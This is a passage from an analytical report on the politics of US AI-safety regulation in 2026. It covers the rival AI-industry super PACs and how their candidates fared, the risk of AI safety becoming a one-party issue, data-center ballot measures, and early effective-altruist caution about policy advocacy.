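The industry's campaign against state AI safety laws has failed so far, but it has affected what advocates are willing to trade. If the FRONTIER Act passes with its limits on the states intact but its federal duties weakened, the campaign could undo much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

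### The opposing money

The AI industry was divided in its campaigning. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded a rival network, Public First, a few months after Leading the Future appeared. Anthropic became its main funder, giving $40 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) treats the contest between the two networks as a split within the industry over how AI should develop.

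Anthropic specified that its donations to the non-profit were not for elections, according to Sledge. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for staff or issue advertising frees other donations for campaigns. Some of Anthropic's leaders also gave directly, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who contributed $1 million to the super PACs. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

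Leading the Future also drew opponents with no connection to Anthropic. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than fifty groups, including environmental and immigrant organizations, that asked politicians to refuse the network's money. The groups worried more about jobs, surveillance and corporate power than about catastrophes.

The super PAC campaign for light regulation began as an attempt to intimidate supporters of regulation, but by 6 November, super PACs that favored safeguards had spent $44.4 million on the elections, nearly 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by those that favored light regulation. Gage's total for the groups that favored safeguards includes not only Public First but also newer groups with money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

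Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds Anthropic's donations to those of OpenAI's leaders and investors, for a total of more than $180 million before the elections. The center argues that a few wealthy donors on both sides are drowning out everyone else, and it wants tighter limits on election spending. If safety laws come to depend on one company's donations, they may also become easier to dismiss as that company's attempt to burden its rivals.

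### What the industry's money bought

Leading the Future did most of its spending in the primaries. Sledge found that it and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A researcher at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much voters disliked data centers and AI systems.

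Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It backed candidates in three competitive races, and all three lost. Of these, it spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where it put $4.8 million into supporting the Republican Darline Graham. The other two were Republicans running for the House in Montana and North Carolina.

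The network could still list many winners because candidates in safe seats nearly always win. Supporting them may have earned some goodwill but probably changed few results. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes how both sides also spent money on state elections. This spending matters because most AI laws begin in state legislatures.

The losses aren't strong evidence about the effect of the money either. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and all three of the network's losing candidates in competitive races were Republicans. If each had an 80% chance of losing without any help, all three would lose about half the time, so their defeats are weak evidence that AI money was useless or harmful. Gage gives a similar warning about the newer anti-industry groups' wins. Most of the candidates they opposed were also Republicans, and those defeats are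 hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

Even some people close to the network were disappointed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and described itself as "a multi-cycle effort", pointing to 2028. Because it is already organized, one bad election is unlikely to end it.

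### Did the early bills create this opposition?

Adam Kovacevich, head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks early support for state laws created the Leading the Future network. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he argues that its founders were responding directly to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation. Without that, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." He knows the industry well, but he did not found the network, and his group had opposed SB 1047. He also puts much of the blame on Anthropic's support for state bills rather than on the legislators and non-profits who first proposed them.

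The rival explanation is that AI companies mobilized because they had more and more money at stake and had just seen the cryptocurrency industry use a super PAC successfully. If so, state safety bills at most gave the network a convenient target. The order of events supports parts of both explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Cryptocurrency companies and investors form Fairshake |
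| December 2023 | Ben Horowitz says his firm will back candidates who support technology and oppose those who don't |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | The US Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| November 2025 | Leading the Future names Bores as its first target |

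Andreessen Horowitz, one of Leading the Future's biggest backers, was also a major donor to Fairshake, so it had both the model and the intention before anyone introduced a frontier safety bill in California. Horowitz may have been reacting partly to Biden's executive order, which came out six weeks before his statement. But he complained about technology regulation in general, and his firm was also fighting rules on cryptocurrency.

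The eleven months between the veto and the launch also make SB 1047 less likely to be the immediate cause. During that time, industry leaders first gave money to Trump's inauguration. The moratorium then failed eight weeks before the launch, which would have given them a good reason to want more allies in Congress. The timing fits the RAISE Act equally well, since Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it.

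Leading the Future's choice of targets is better evidence for Kovacevich's view. As of late October 2026, its filings showed it spending money to defeat only one candidate, Bores. Three of the four states where it started have also since enacted frontier AI laws. Any industry would care about these large states, but the attack on Bores is hard to explain without the RAISE Act. Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of the technology industry, accused the network of setting out to punish Democrats for AI safety and accountability bills. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, likewise describes an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

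The network's own statements are less specific. Its launch announcement does not mention SB 1047, the RAISE Act, or catastrophic risk. The omission is only weak evidence that other aims mattered more, because a group founded to stop those bills might avoid naming them if it knew that voters liked them.

The growth in the industry's value is harder to dismiss as an explanation. OpenAI was worth roughly $80 billion when Wiener introduced SB 1047, and Campaign Legal Center put its value at close to $1 trillion in September 2026. A law that reduced the company's value by 0.02 percent would have cost its owners about $16 million at the earlier valuation and $200 million at the later one, which is more than Leading the Future has raised. Investors therefore had reason to organize against even mild regulation.

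Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections, and Smith links the loss to the change in Congress. If fear of new AI rules caused only 1% of it, that would still be $25 billion. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, but losses on this scale would explain why they would pay for influence even without a dramatic safety bill.

Industry groups also fought many laws unrelated to catastrophic risks. In March 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on AI discrimination after trade groups lobbied against it. Later that year trade groups opposed a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children, which Governor Newsom vetoed. In August and September 2025 Meta started its own super PACs for state elections, promising to support AI development and parents' control over what their children do online. The proposed federal moratorium would have blocked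 most state AI laws regardless of subject, and Trump's executive order singled out Colorado's AI discrimination law rather than California's safety law.

The breadth of the industry's opposition is the strongest reason to doubt that frontier safety bills created it. If the industry had mainly been responding to SB 1047 and its successors, it could have asked Congress to override only laws on frontier models, but it asked for much more. However, trade groups fought most of the other bills with their existing staff, and nobody spent $8 million to defeat the sponsor of a bill on chatbots or hiring.

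AI companies and their investors would most likely have built something like Leading the Future in time for the 2026 elections even without the frontier bills. The bills probably made supporters of AI safety its first targets, and may have brought the launch forward by some months. Only that extra attention to safety supporters counts as backlash under the definition used for SB 1047, and it fell mainly on Bores. If safety advocates had stayed out of state politics, legislators would still have introduced hundreds of bills on deepfakes, discrimination and children's safety, giving the industry a reason to seek preemption.

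## When AI safety becomes identified with one party

Leading the Future and Public First disagree about how to regulate AI, but each runs one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. According to Gage, Public First's side believes that both parties have to own the issue. A cause identified with one party may do well while that party governs, but when the other takes over, its laws may be repealed and its advocates ignored. Early advocates can accidentally tie their cause to one party if their first sponsors, donors and allies all come from that side.

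### Three kinds of polarization

People use the word "polarization" for at least three things. Voters are polarized when Republicans and Democrats give different answers to the same policy question. Politicians can sort themselves by party even when voters haven't, for example if nearly all of a bill's supporters in Congress are Democrats but Republican voters like it too. And a party owns an issue when voters trust it more than its rival to handle that issue, as Americans have often trusted Democrats on health care and Republicans on defense. A party can own an issue even when nearly everyone shares the goal, such as good hospitals or a capable army.

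When politicians split along party lines, voters can start to disagree too. Few people have time to study a policy, so many use a trusted leader's position as a shortcut. In experiments published in 2003 by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students judged welfare proposals that were either generous or strict. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported a proposal, they mostly followed their party, even if it backed the version they would otherwise have disliked. They also denied that the label had influenced them.

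Climate change shows how partisan an issue can become. In Gallup polls of the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points. In between, Republican leaders had opposed the Kyoto treaty on emissions, and Al Gore, a former Democratic presidential candidate, had become the best-known campaigner for action. Other things also changed in those years, including what people watched on television, but advocates for AI safety have good reason to worry about their cause becoming identified with a prominent politician from one party.

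### How the first state AI laws divided legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how party divisions over AI began. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey, and 129 offices in 44 states, about 2%, replied. They also examined the testimony, debates and votes behind four sets of state AI rules enacted between 2019 and 2022.

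The legislators mostly agreed about aims but much less about methods. Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and 73% chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over one that played those risks down. But 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 points less likely to support giving government more staff and expertise on AI.

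| State rules | What they did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the software that scores defendants' risk before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | Required employers to get consent before using AI on video interviews, then to report applicants' race in some cases | Both parties in 2019, some Republicans against in 2021 |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination | Party line |
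| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favor |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four partisan triggers, features of a debate that can set off party loyalties. One is how the problem is defined. In Idaho, supporters first argued that risk scores could hide racial bias, and a Republican on the committee denied that any such bias existed. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and argued only that people should be able to see how it worked. Nobody in either chamber voted against the revised bill.

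The choice of policy tool can also trigger a partisan split. In 2019, Illinois Republicans readily supported requiring employers to tell job applicants about their use of AI. Two years later, some of them thought that requiring employers to report statistics would burden small businesses too much, even though the requirement had no means of enforcement.

Who testifies also matters. In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics appeared. The vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics testified on facial recognition, all in favor of restrictions, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. One was from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. An industry can also push Republicans toward regulation. In Idaho, the trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill because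 software that lets more defendants go home without bail would cost its members business.

The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem to which legislators attach an issue. A subsystem is the set of people, institutions and settled arguments around a subject such as policing or insurance. AI falls under many subsystems, so advocates can look for the one where the parties fight least, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Supporters of the facial recognition bill avoided a purely criminal justice debate by combining schools with policing. In Idaho, a witness described how the state had mishandled an algorithm for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. The testimony reframed a bail bill as one about government use of technology and won over legislators who had opposed it.

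Such opportunities later became rarer as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had positions, technology companies began to coordinate their lobbying, and legislators moved from notice and disclosure requirements to stronger rules. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step, while Republicans may have accepted them because those rules approved the use of AI and might prevent stronger ones.

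Frontier safety bills avoid some of these triggers. Neither party has a long-standing position on whether an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, and SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information. Governments that replaced "safety" with "security" also, in effect, moved the subject into a policy area that Republicans like better. The alliances that formed around SB 1047 instead pushed AI safety toward being identified with the left. Dean Ball feared that it would become a generic left-wing cause if unions and campaigners against disinformation testified for it.

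### What this study can establish

The survey is too small to show that the parties agreed. About 43 of the 129 respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans, so the difference between the parties on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of up to about 18 points. The survey could easily miss a real gap of ten points. The large gaps, such as the one on formal regulation, are more reliable. The 2% of legislators who answered the email may also be more interested in AI than those who didn't. Nobody from California replied, and the first frontier bill appeared there two years later.

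Studying only enacted laws can also understate how often AI bills set off a party fight. Suppose ten bills set off a fight and two of them pass, while ten others avoid one and six of them pass. Someone who looked only at the eight laws would conclude that three quarters of AI bills avoid a fight, when the true figure is half. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe bills that party conflict had killed, but they argue that the bills that passed still show how conflict begins.

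Colorado's facial recognition bill also differed from the insurance bill in several ways at once. It had academic witnesses, weak opponents, a government target and less emphasis on race, and any of these could explain its Republican votes. The study is therefore a good source of warnings, but it can't show which matter most.

### What opinion surveys show

Surveys can seem to contradict each other about whether voters have divided over AI, mainly because they ask about different things.

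| Survey | Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI's increased use in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Pew, March 2025 | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |
| Pew, March 2025 | Trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively | 33% | 54% |
| Annenberg, February to March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |

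*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew Research Center figures showing nearly identical levels of concern in the two parties in June 2025. The parties reached that level from opposite directions, so the similarity may be temporary. Since 2023, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited had fallen by nine points, while the share of Democrats had risen from 46% to 51%. If both trends continued at the same pace for another two years, the share would be 15 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

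Answers about trust also depend on who is in office. Pew asked Americans whether they trusted the US to regulate AI two months after Trump took over from Biden, and Republicans were more trusting than Democrats. Some Republicans may have expected Trump to regulate well, and others may have trusted him not to regulate much.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens a question closer to policy. Even a majority of Republicans thought the government had done too little, but the 24-point gap in the table contradicts the opening of ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, which describes Democrats, independents and Republicans as wanting more regulation "in roughly equal measure".

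Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest gap of any issue tested, compared with 75 on immigration. Any question that names two presidential candidates will divide people by party, so the 65-point gap is weak evidence about AI. It is more informative that 24% expected the two to have done about equally well on AI, against 7% on immigration, which suggests that neither party owned the issue in early 2026. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw "real potential rewards to either party" for convincing the public that it had the right approach.

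Local officials' views are similarly mixed. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in 2021 that officials of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats supported government regulation of AI more strongly in both years, but support among Republicans had grown to a majority by 2023. The new technology seems to have influenced Republican officials more than their party did, since the party had not yet sent a clear signal.

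The experiments on party labels were not about AI, so the size of any effect on support for AI rules is uncertain, but it is likely to be large on a subject most voters haven't studied.

### One president's order and the next one's accord

Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the obvious example of AI safety rules that were lost when the presidency changed parties. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

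The revocation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, on subjects from immigration to ethics rules, and would probably have cancelled the AI order whatever it contained. AI orders had not always changed with the president, since Biden left in place two that Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020, on AI research and on federal agencies' use of AI. But the Republican platform had named Biden's order months earlier, which signaled to the party's politicians that opposing it was the party's position. The order had also combined testing of powerful models with measures on civil rights and workers, which, under Jacobson and colleagues' scheme, attached a new subject to several that the parties were already fighting over.

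Trump's own actions in 2026 complicate the identification of AI safety with one party. On 29 September, he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord was "morally binding" and left open the possibility of later legislation, according to webindia123 (2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). It created no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

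Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair criticism of the accord as regulation, but it may still be useful as a signal to Republicans. In January 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. On average, Republicans moved toward whichever position they thought was his. If his signature has a similar effect on AI, Republican legislators will find it easier to support independent audits than they did when the best-known safety policy was Biden's.

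Trump's approach also closely resembles Biden's. In July 2023 Biden obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including outside testing of models before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both his document and Trump's. Presidents from both parties have thus asked the same companies for similar things three years apart, which would be surprising if AI safety had become identified with one party.

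Republicans in the states have also been active on AI. Utah passed a law in 2024 that requires some businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. In June 2025 Texas enacted a broader AI law by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican whose first draft had resembled Colorado's. In December 2025 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed protections for chatbot users and limits on data centers. Doug Fiefia's transparency bill in Utah came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. But the three states that have enacted frontier safety laws, California, New York and Illinois, all had Democratic governors and legislatures at the time. Politicians have divided by party over frontier safety more than voters have.

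### What happened to Public First's candidates

Public First tried to prevent this sorting by supporting candidates from both parties. The Democrats it supported won in November. Gage lists Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, in California. Among the Republicans it supported, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, Rhett Marques lost in Alabama and Scott Singer lost in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only one who won, and he ran against an independent rather than a Democrat.

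Public First's results are weak evidence that voters don't reward Republicans for supporting AI safety, because Leading the Future's results had the same pattern. Its three Republicans in competitive races lost, and in Florida it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer, whom Public First backed, by 51.5% to 46.4%. Public First had spent $857,426 on Singer, more than three times what Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

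| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future, leaving out safe seats | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

Predicting that every Democrat in this table would win and every Republican would lose would have been right 12 times out of 13. Predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right only 8 times. The election was a Democratic wave, and the candidates' positions on AI had little detectable effect on the results.

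The results still matter for the cause because they leave Public First with four newly elected Democratic allies in the next Congress and only one Republican winner, a partisan tilt it tried to avoid. An ordinary swing against the president's party can divide politicians on AI safety along party lines even if no voter is thinking about AI.

Some groups want AI safety to be a Democratic issue. Gage describes a populist faction that wants to make AI companies' money a political liability and Democrats the party that stands up to those companies. One of the faction's super PACs, Tomorrow Together, has a leader who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, and all six of its targets were Republicans who lost. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million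 attacking Democrats. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis that found Democratic candidates in more than 130 federal and state races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers.

Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, urged Republicans to win back the AI issue by 2028 by writing Trump's accord into law (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer 2026). This is encouraging for safety advocates, because two parties competing to own an issue may each offer more than either would alone. The danger would be Republicans deciding that the issue was lost and attacking it instead.

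### Are votes against data centers votes for safety?

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They voted against the industry on 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports 21 measures in Ohio. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them outright. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing over $450 million.

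These votes crossed party lines. Defiance, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana are all in counties that Trump won easily in 2024. Members of Congress are more divided than their voters. Rouhandeh describes a scorecard that rates them from one (AI skeptic) to five (AI booster). Scores were mixed across the parties overall, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

The people who voted against data centers mostly had local reasons. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and the speed of construction, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about pollution that Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. A safety law would not address these complaints. SB 53 lets a company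 build wherever it likes as long as it publishes its safety plans. And a town's ban on a data center may just move the same training run to another county.

A person's position on data centers doesn't determine their position on AI safety. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Trump announced the safety accord and support for more data centers on the same day in September. Somebody could also oppose every data center and dismiss warnings of catastrophe.

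Still, many people may hold both views. In the Annenberg survey, about two thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and nearly half opposed a new data center in their area. Based on those totals alone, the overlap could be anywhere from about 15% of respondents to nearly half. An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, but it can't show the overlap either because it combined the two subjects in one question. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that even more voters gave that weight to other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

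Hostility to data centers is therefore better evidence that voters distrust the industry than that they want audits or incident reports. It may make politicians less afraid to vote to require them. It also tempts safety advocates to ally with opponents of data centers, and they could lose Republican support in Congress by doing so, because data centers already divide the parties there more clearly than AI as a whole does.

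### Requiring co-sponsors from both parties

The usual advice for avoiding a party label is to introduce bills only with sponsors from both parties. Bills in Congress often need support from both parties anyway, because most need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and from January a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. The main federal frontier AI bills have followed this advice. Obernolte and Trahan come from different parties, as do Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a 2025 Senate bill to evaluate advanced AI.

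The case for such a rule is much weaker in a state that one party controls. Suppose a one-party bill would be worth 10 if it lasted, and has a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of surviving the next change of government. Its expected value is 3. Finding sponsors in the other party lowers the chance of passing to 40% but raises the chance of survival to 90%. The compromise bill is then better only if it would be worth more than 8.3 if it lasted, which leaves little room for concessions. If the governing party is so secure that even its one-party bill has a 90% chance of surviving, the compromise would have to be worth more than 15, which is 50% more than the original bill.

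California is close to that second situation. Democrats dominated the legislature that passed SB 1047, and the bill's most effective opponents were also Democrats, including Newsom and eight members of Congress. A Republican co-sponsor would have done little to reassure them. A strict rule would also have given a small minority a veto over every safety bill in the state.

The example leaves out the harm that one state's partisan law might do elsewhere. If Republicans in Texas or Florida come to see frontier safety as a California cause, a choice made in Sacramento will have made advocates' work in those states harder. But one co-sponsor may not prevent that. Voters take their cues mainly from leaders they recognize, so a president's attack on a bill will influence them more than a little-known legislator's support for it.

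It makes more sense to seek sponsors from both parties than to insist on them, and to start before the parties have taken positions. Greg Chaney could change the subject of Idaho's debate in 2019 because his colleagues did not yet have a Republican party line on algorithms to follow. At that time, recruiting a Republican took a phone call and some rewriting. Once a president or a party platform has condemned a policy, a Republican who sponsors it may have to risk a primary challenge.

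## The early norm of caution about AI policy advocacy

Advocates could most easily have found sponsors in both parties before either party cared about advanced AI. But few of the people worried about advanced AI were asking legislators for anything then, and many had been advised not to hurry. The advice came mainly from effective altruism, a movement that includes 80,000 Hours and whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

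The written advice was milder than some people remember. They recall a rule against approaching governments at all, but some of the people who wrote the advice were paying for policy work in Washington at the time.

### What the advice said

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky warned that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good". He believed publicity about the risks had already led to some misleading media coverage, which could bring premature or counterproductive regulation. He went ahead anyway because he thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and that his organization was well placed to avoid the pitfalls.

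A year later, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) explained in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* why a young movement should be wary of steps it can't undo. Such steps destroy option value, which is the expected value of still having a choice available. For example, an apolitical movement can ally itself with a party at any time, but will struggle to become apolitical again. They were writing about effective altruism as a whole, but the reasoning also applies to a new policy field. They added that a movement has to resist such a step every time the opportunity arises. If it has a 5% chance of giving in each year, the chance that it gives in within 20 years is 64%.

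80,000 Hours gives the most detailed advice in its article on accidental harm, first published in 2018 and later revised. It advises people to run a project past others who know the field, and to drop it if "a significant minority" expect it to do significant harm. It generally recommends working in an area for one to three years before leading an independent or high-stakes project. It also recommends avoiding hard-to-reverse steps where possible, including media campaigns that reach many people for the first time.

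*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an 80,000 Hours career review from about 2021, applied this caution to AI. It suggested spending the first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It gave the unilateralist's curse as an example of how easily people could make things worse by accident.

Neither of these told people to avoid government. In 2017, Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* had already advised readers on which policy roles to aim for and how to get them. After talking to senior officials and congressional staff, 80,000 Hours also urged a significant number of people to build expertise in US AI policy, so that knowledgeable people would be in place before the most important decisions. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser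 guessed that the "AI crunch time" for those decisions, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He thought one good option in the meantime was to build credibility through years of dedicated work.

### How far people followed it

Open Philanthropy funded policy work despite its caution. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) lists 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance. By its rough estimates, 22 went almost entirely to such work, including 14 in 2020. The recipients included established Washington think tanks, and some of the money paid for training and advice for governments.

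The success that inspired Open Philanthropy began with research but also involved politicians. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers took their findings directly to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff were already working on a similar plan. The resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

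Newcomers had more trouble getting money. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, a complaint published in August 2022, describes five applicants that the fund had rejected. Three wanted to start think tanks, one wanted to run a mass campaign, and one already worked at an established think tank. The author, whose own policy project the fund had supported in 2019, thought all five looked competent. Some applicants said the fund had told them it saw large downside risks but could not say what they were. Others heard that an anonymous person had vetoed their grant.

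Asya Bergal, who ran the fund, replied that it regularly paid for policy research but set a "much higher" bar for projects that dealt with policymakers. She could think of three grants to such projects in the previous year, two of them for new projects. Her reply is the clearest evidence that a funder treated contact with government as unusually dangerous.

The rejections themselves are weaker evidence of a norm about AI policy. None of the five projects focused on AI, and a funder may reject a project because it seems useless rather than harmful. Habryka, probably the most skeptical of the fund's managers, said he had seen many attempts to get smarter people into government fail and had heard from many people that it was hard to think clearly while working there. These are reasons to doubt policy work even if it carries no risk of harm.

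The public record also understates how much policy work was going on. Habryka wrote that nearly all the fund's policy applicants asked it not to publish a description of their grant, so the fund often referred promising applicants to private donors. After public interest in AI surged, outsiders asked why nobody had started on policy ten years earlier. People in Washington answered that they had been working on it for some time, in ordinary jobs at think tanks and in government.

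The advice also became cruder as people repeated it. Even before 2020, some people complained that careful warnings about harmful projects had turned into an instruction not to start projects at all, and that useful work had been lost as a result. It is hard to tell how many people heard that version, because the rule was unwritten and the evidence for it is mostly the memories of people who resented it.

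### Why the advice was so cautious

People were cautious about AI policy advocacy mainly because nobody knew which policies would help. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by favoring countries with lower safety standards. It called this "sign uncertainty" because even the direction of the effect was unclear.

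It used a hypothetical $1 million grant to show why this mattered. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of expected benefit now costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. If the possible harm were 200 units instead of 100, the expected value would be zero.

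Such uncertainty is a reason to wait only if people can learn something in the meantime. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so acting now is worth 20. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time would raise this to 40, because advocates would go ahead only if the result was favorable:

0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 40.

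Waiting for the study is then better if the opportunity has more than a 50% chance of still being available when the study is finished. If the study is no more reliable than a coin toss, waiting gains nothing.

Research had not produced much clarity by 2021. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people and found very little agreement about which would do more good than harm, possibly even less than a few years before. He cautioned that several people, including himself, had tried to settle such questions without much success. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* later described 15 different views of the problem, which led to different recommendations. This disagreement was a good reason to doubt any particular proposal, but it also made waiting for research less attractive.

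Another reason for caution was the fear of seeming eccentric. Bergal worried that policymakers would see people concerned about the long-term future as unrealistic or incompetent. 80,000 Hours warned that an unusual private life makes a project's failure a better news story, even if the two are unrelated. It also said in its career review that an unconventional past could cause problems in politically sensitive jobs.

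Some people also feared starting a race between states. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey used the term "strategic risks" for harm that could come from how powerful actors reacted to the prospect of transformative AI. A minister who hears that AI may be dangerous because it is so powerful might decide that his country needs it first. Campaigners were therefore advised to avoid the phrase "AI arms race" and not to suggest that a decisive advantage was within reach. This concern weakened after China announced its AI ambitions in 2017, because one more meeting was then unlikely to alert a major government to anything new.

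The unilateralist's curse gave people a reason to doubt their own judgment that an action was worthwhile if others could have taken it but had not. These four reasons support different parts of the argument for holding back.

| Reason for caution | What it supports | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew which policies would help | The expected harm of acting exceeds what waiting forgoes | Research might not settle the question in time |
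| Advocates might seem eccentric | Single acts have large effects in a thin field, and those effects persist | A more credible person could make the same case |
| Governments might start a race | The effects persist, and the expected harm is large | Major governments were already interested |
| The most optimistic person decides | Uncoordinated entrants err harmfully more often than a group would | They can consult each other first |

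The comparison between acting now and waiting had the least support. Knowing little about policy reduces the expected value of acting now, but advocates also needed to estimate how much they would lose by missing an opportunity.

### Objections at the time

Critics of the funders' caution said the funders often left out that estimate. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* argues that refusing a grant also carries risks. A project may miss a policy window, as some did during the COVID-19 pandemic, or go ahead without the money to hire a good communications person. It also warns that a habit of funding research but not action would create a movement that welcomed thinkers and shut out people who wanted to act.

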